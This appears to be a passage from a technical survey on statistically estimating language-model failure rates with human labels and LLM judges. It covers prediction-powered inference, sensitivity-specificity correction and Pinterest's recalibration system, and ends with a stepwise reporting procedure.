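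Measured gains on language models are modest. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a smaller model to guess where outcomes vary. On one benchmark, this reduced the mean squared error to 83.7% of that of uniform sampling, compared with 91.4% when group size alone determined the allocation. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) recommend starting with labels in proportion to group size. They found that unequal allocation can increase the error when a judge gives confident scores to responses on which human labels vary. When they used a pilot to choose the allocation and pooled all the labels, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time on one dataset.

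### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) combines a small number of human labels with a judge's labels for all the traffic. People label a random sample and find a fraction y of failures. The judge flags a fraction J_sample of the same sample and J_all of the whole traffic. The estimate is

y + λ × (J_all − J_sample).

The same correction applies to deployment-weighted scores, but a random sample of the traffic needs no weights. The original method uses λ = 1, while a later version, PPI++, chooses λ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible.

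This choice matters a lot when failures are rare. For example, a judge might flag 98% of failures and 3% of non-failures, and we might have 1,000 human labels.

| True failure rate | Human labels alone | PPI with λ = 1 | PPI with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 points | 0.53 points | 0.48 points |
| 1% | 0.31 points | 0.54 points | 0.28 points |

At a 10% failure rate, using the judge halves the standard error. At a 1% failure rate, most of the judge's flags are false, so setting λ = 1 gives a worse estimate than using the human labels alone, and even the best λ, about 0.25, gives only a slightly better one.

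Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, apply the formula within each group and add up the results:

sum over g of w_g × [y_g + λ_g × (J_all,g − J_sample,g)].

Each group has its own λ_g, so the estimate can rely more on the judge in groups where the judge is more accurate. Fisch and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the estimate's variance is never higher than that of PPI++ without groups. But grouping and correcting partly use the same information. When Liu, Zou and colleagues first sorted responses into ten groups by judge score, the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5% in their main tests.

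The transport estimate can take the judge's place in the PPI formula. It equals the average soft label over all the traffic, so the average difference between human labels and soft labels in a random sample measures its error. In the example where more legal questions raised the estimate to 76%, 200 human labels and λ = 1 would on average bring it back to the true 16.4%, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The 200 labels alone would give a standard error of 2.6 points, so the transport estimate adds no precision in this case. There seems to be no published test of PPI with a transport estimate.

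### Correcting the judge's errors

A judge often supplies nearly all the labels, and its errors can outnumber the real failures. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of items violate a policy and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false.

Adjusted count can correct for this, with the judge as the classifier. If the judge flags a fraction q_F of failures (its *sensitivity*), a fraction q_N of non-failures (one minus its *specificity*) and a fraction p of the traffic, the corrected failure rate is

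(p − q_N)/(q_F − q_N).

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to correct the results of screening tests.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) examines which corrections remain valid when failures are more common in the labelled set than in the traffic. The table shows the results of applying the paper's five methods to the judge with a sensitivity of 98% and a false-positive rate of 3%, when half of the labelled items are failures and the true failure rate in deployment is 1%. Conditional calibration multiplies the share of traffic that the judge flags by the failure rate among flagged items in the labelled set, does the same for unflagged traffic, and adds the two products.

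| Method | What must be the same in both samples | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw count | Nothing, but the judge's errors must cancel | 3.95% |
| Labelled set's failure rate | Failure rate | 50% |
| PPI with λ = 1 | Average difference between human and judge labels | 3.45% |
| Conditional calibration | Chance of failure given the judge's label | 5.8% |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Chance of each judge label given the true outcome | 1.00% |

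Only the last method gives the right answer, because it requires only that the judge's error rates on failures and on non-failures be the same in both samples. PPI is still the better choice when the human labels come from a random sample of the traffic itself. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that PPI then has lower variance in large samples than the sensitivity correction. The sensitivity correction is the better choice when a developer reuses labels from an evaluation set whose mix differs from the traffic's.

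The sensitivity correction doesn't necessarily reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1% and the judge flags 90% of failures and 0.1% of non-failures (q_N). For a standard error of a quarter of the failure rate, measuring q_N takes about 20,000 labelled non-failures, while measuring the failure rate directly takes 16,000 random labels. The correction saves labels when the 20,000 are reused for later traffic. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none gave a lower variance than using the same human labels for a direct estimate. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini gave a lower variance than the direct estimate.

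A likelihood method from April 2026 uses both kinds of label at once. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, choose θ, q_F and q_N to maximise

n_11 log(θq_F) + n_10 log(θ(1 − q_F)) + n_01 log((1 − θ)q_N) + n_00 log((1 − θ)(1 − q_N)) + m_1 log p + m_0 log(1 − p),

where p = θq_F + (1 − θ)q_N. The first four counts come from the human-labelled sample: flagged failures, missed failures, false alarms and correctly passed items. The other two are the items that the judge flagged and passed in the rest of the traffic. Shen and colleagues restrict q_F and q_N to ranges estimated from the human labels, which stops a small sample from producing implausible values.

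The restriction reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly the effect of 10% more human labels. A version that also groups responses by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% when labels were scarce. But the estimate is biased if the ranges are wrong. At a failure rate of 1%, an error in q_N causes 99 times as much bias as an equal error in q_F. The method also assumes that both samples come from the same traffic, so a curated evaluation set can't supply the human labels.

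### When the judge's accuracy changes

A correction measured on one model's responses may be wrong for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured q_F − q_N for judges grading answers to exam questions. This difference is one for a perfect judge and zero for one that guesses. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, it was 0.38 on responses from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 on responses from Gemma 3 12B. In mathematics, the figures were 0.52 and 0.40.

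The correction divides by this difference, so a small value magnifies any mismatch. When Fiedler used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma's accuracy in biology 33 percentage points below Qwen's, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points below. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,642 human labels, found that safety judges' accuracy also varied with the type of attack and harm, and was often close to chance.

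A small labelled sample from each new setting can reveal such changes. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) learn how a judge's scores relate to more expensive labels on one system, then test whether the average prediction error is zero on other systems. The relationship held for three variants of the system but failed for one designed to be unhelpful, whose average label was 0.31 below the prediction. When the test fails, they either recalibrate the judge or decline to report an absolute score.

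### Continual recalibration at Pinterest

Pinterest's system estimates the fraction of views in production traffic that go to content violating a policy. Each day it draws a sample in which an item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its number of views times a risk score. Violations were 6 to 11 times as common in this sample as in a sample drawn by views alone. A language model labels the sample, and the estimator divides each item's contribution by its probability of selection, so the risk score affects the precision of the estimate but doesn't bias it.

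Tilting the sample too strongly towards high risk scores can widen the confidence interval. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting the sampling by the risk score narrowed the interval by 46%. With the score's fourth power, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the score itself, because a few violations with low scores had very large weights in the estimate. An unfamiliar type of chatbot failure could have the same effect if it gets a low risk score.

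People check a random part of each day's sample to see whether the judge's error rates have changed. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the sensitivity correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the difference between judge and human labels approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect. After a sudden rise in the measured rate, the team relabels the same items and sends the most influential ones to experts before accepting the rise as real.

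Xu and colleagues reuse these labels to measure about 250 experimental versions of the product a day. They divide content into buckets by model score, estimate the violation rate P_b in each bucket from the labelled stream, and calculate

c_1P_1 + c_2P_2 + … + c_BP_B,

where c_b is the share of a version's views in bucket b. This has the same form as the input design, except that the rates come from recent production data instead of a fixed evaluation set. A chatbot developer could likewise estimate the shares with transport and replace each r_k with a failure rate from recently labelled traffic.

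In about 300 audits, the method's 95% interval contained the estimate from direct labelling 92% of the time. Both estimates use labels from the same language model, so the audits can't detect errors in those labels. The method assumes that each bucket has the same violation rate everywhere. This assumption worked across countries but can fail across subjects, because content with the same score may be AI-generated more often in art than in home decoration.

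### A procedure with stopping conditions

A team that wants to report a reweighted failure rate can follow the steps below. Before releasing a new model, the team can run them on the current model, which checks the shares but not the new model's failure rates.

1. Define a failure, and decide which users and dates the rate should cover. Draw a random sample from the traffic log. If the log leaves out some of that traffic, such as business customers, don't report a rate that includes it.
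2. Have people label the sample by category and outcome. If the result is precise enough, report it directly and use reweighting only for periods, user groups or models without labels. If n labels contain no failures, report an upper bound of about 3/n instead of a rate.
3. If a judge supplies further labels, measure its sensitivity and false-positive rate on this model's deployment responses. Don't report a rate from its labels if the interval for q_F − q_N includes zero, or if the uncertainty in q_N is as large as the failure rate itself.
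4. Run the transport estimator on mock traffic with known shares, including very small ones. Stop if it doesn't recover them to the precision the team needs, or if real traffic consistently has a higher leftover cost.
5. Compare the estimated shares with the shares people found in step 2. Stop if they differ by more than sampling error, or if requests that fit no category are common enough to change the conclusion.
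6. Compare each r_k with the category's failure rate in the deployment sample, and replace it where the two clearly differ. If a common category has too few deployment labels for this comparison, don't report an overall rate.
7. Calculate the reweighted rate and compare it with the rate in the random sample. If they differ by more than chance can explain, discard the reweighted rate and report the sample's. Agreement is weak evidence when the sample is small. With 1,000 labels and a 1% failure rate, the comparison has only about an even chance of detecting an error of 0.6 percentage points.
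8. Report the rate with its interval, the dates, and the versions of the model and judge. Label a new random sample on a fixed schedule and after any change to the model, the judge or the product. Withdraw the rate if the new sample contradicts it or if nobody has labelled one by the scheduled date.
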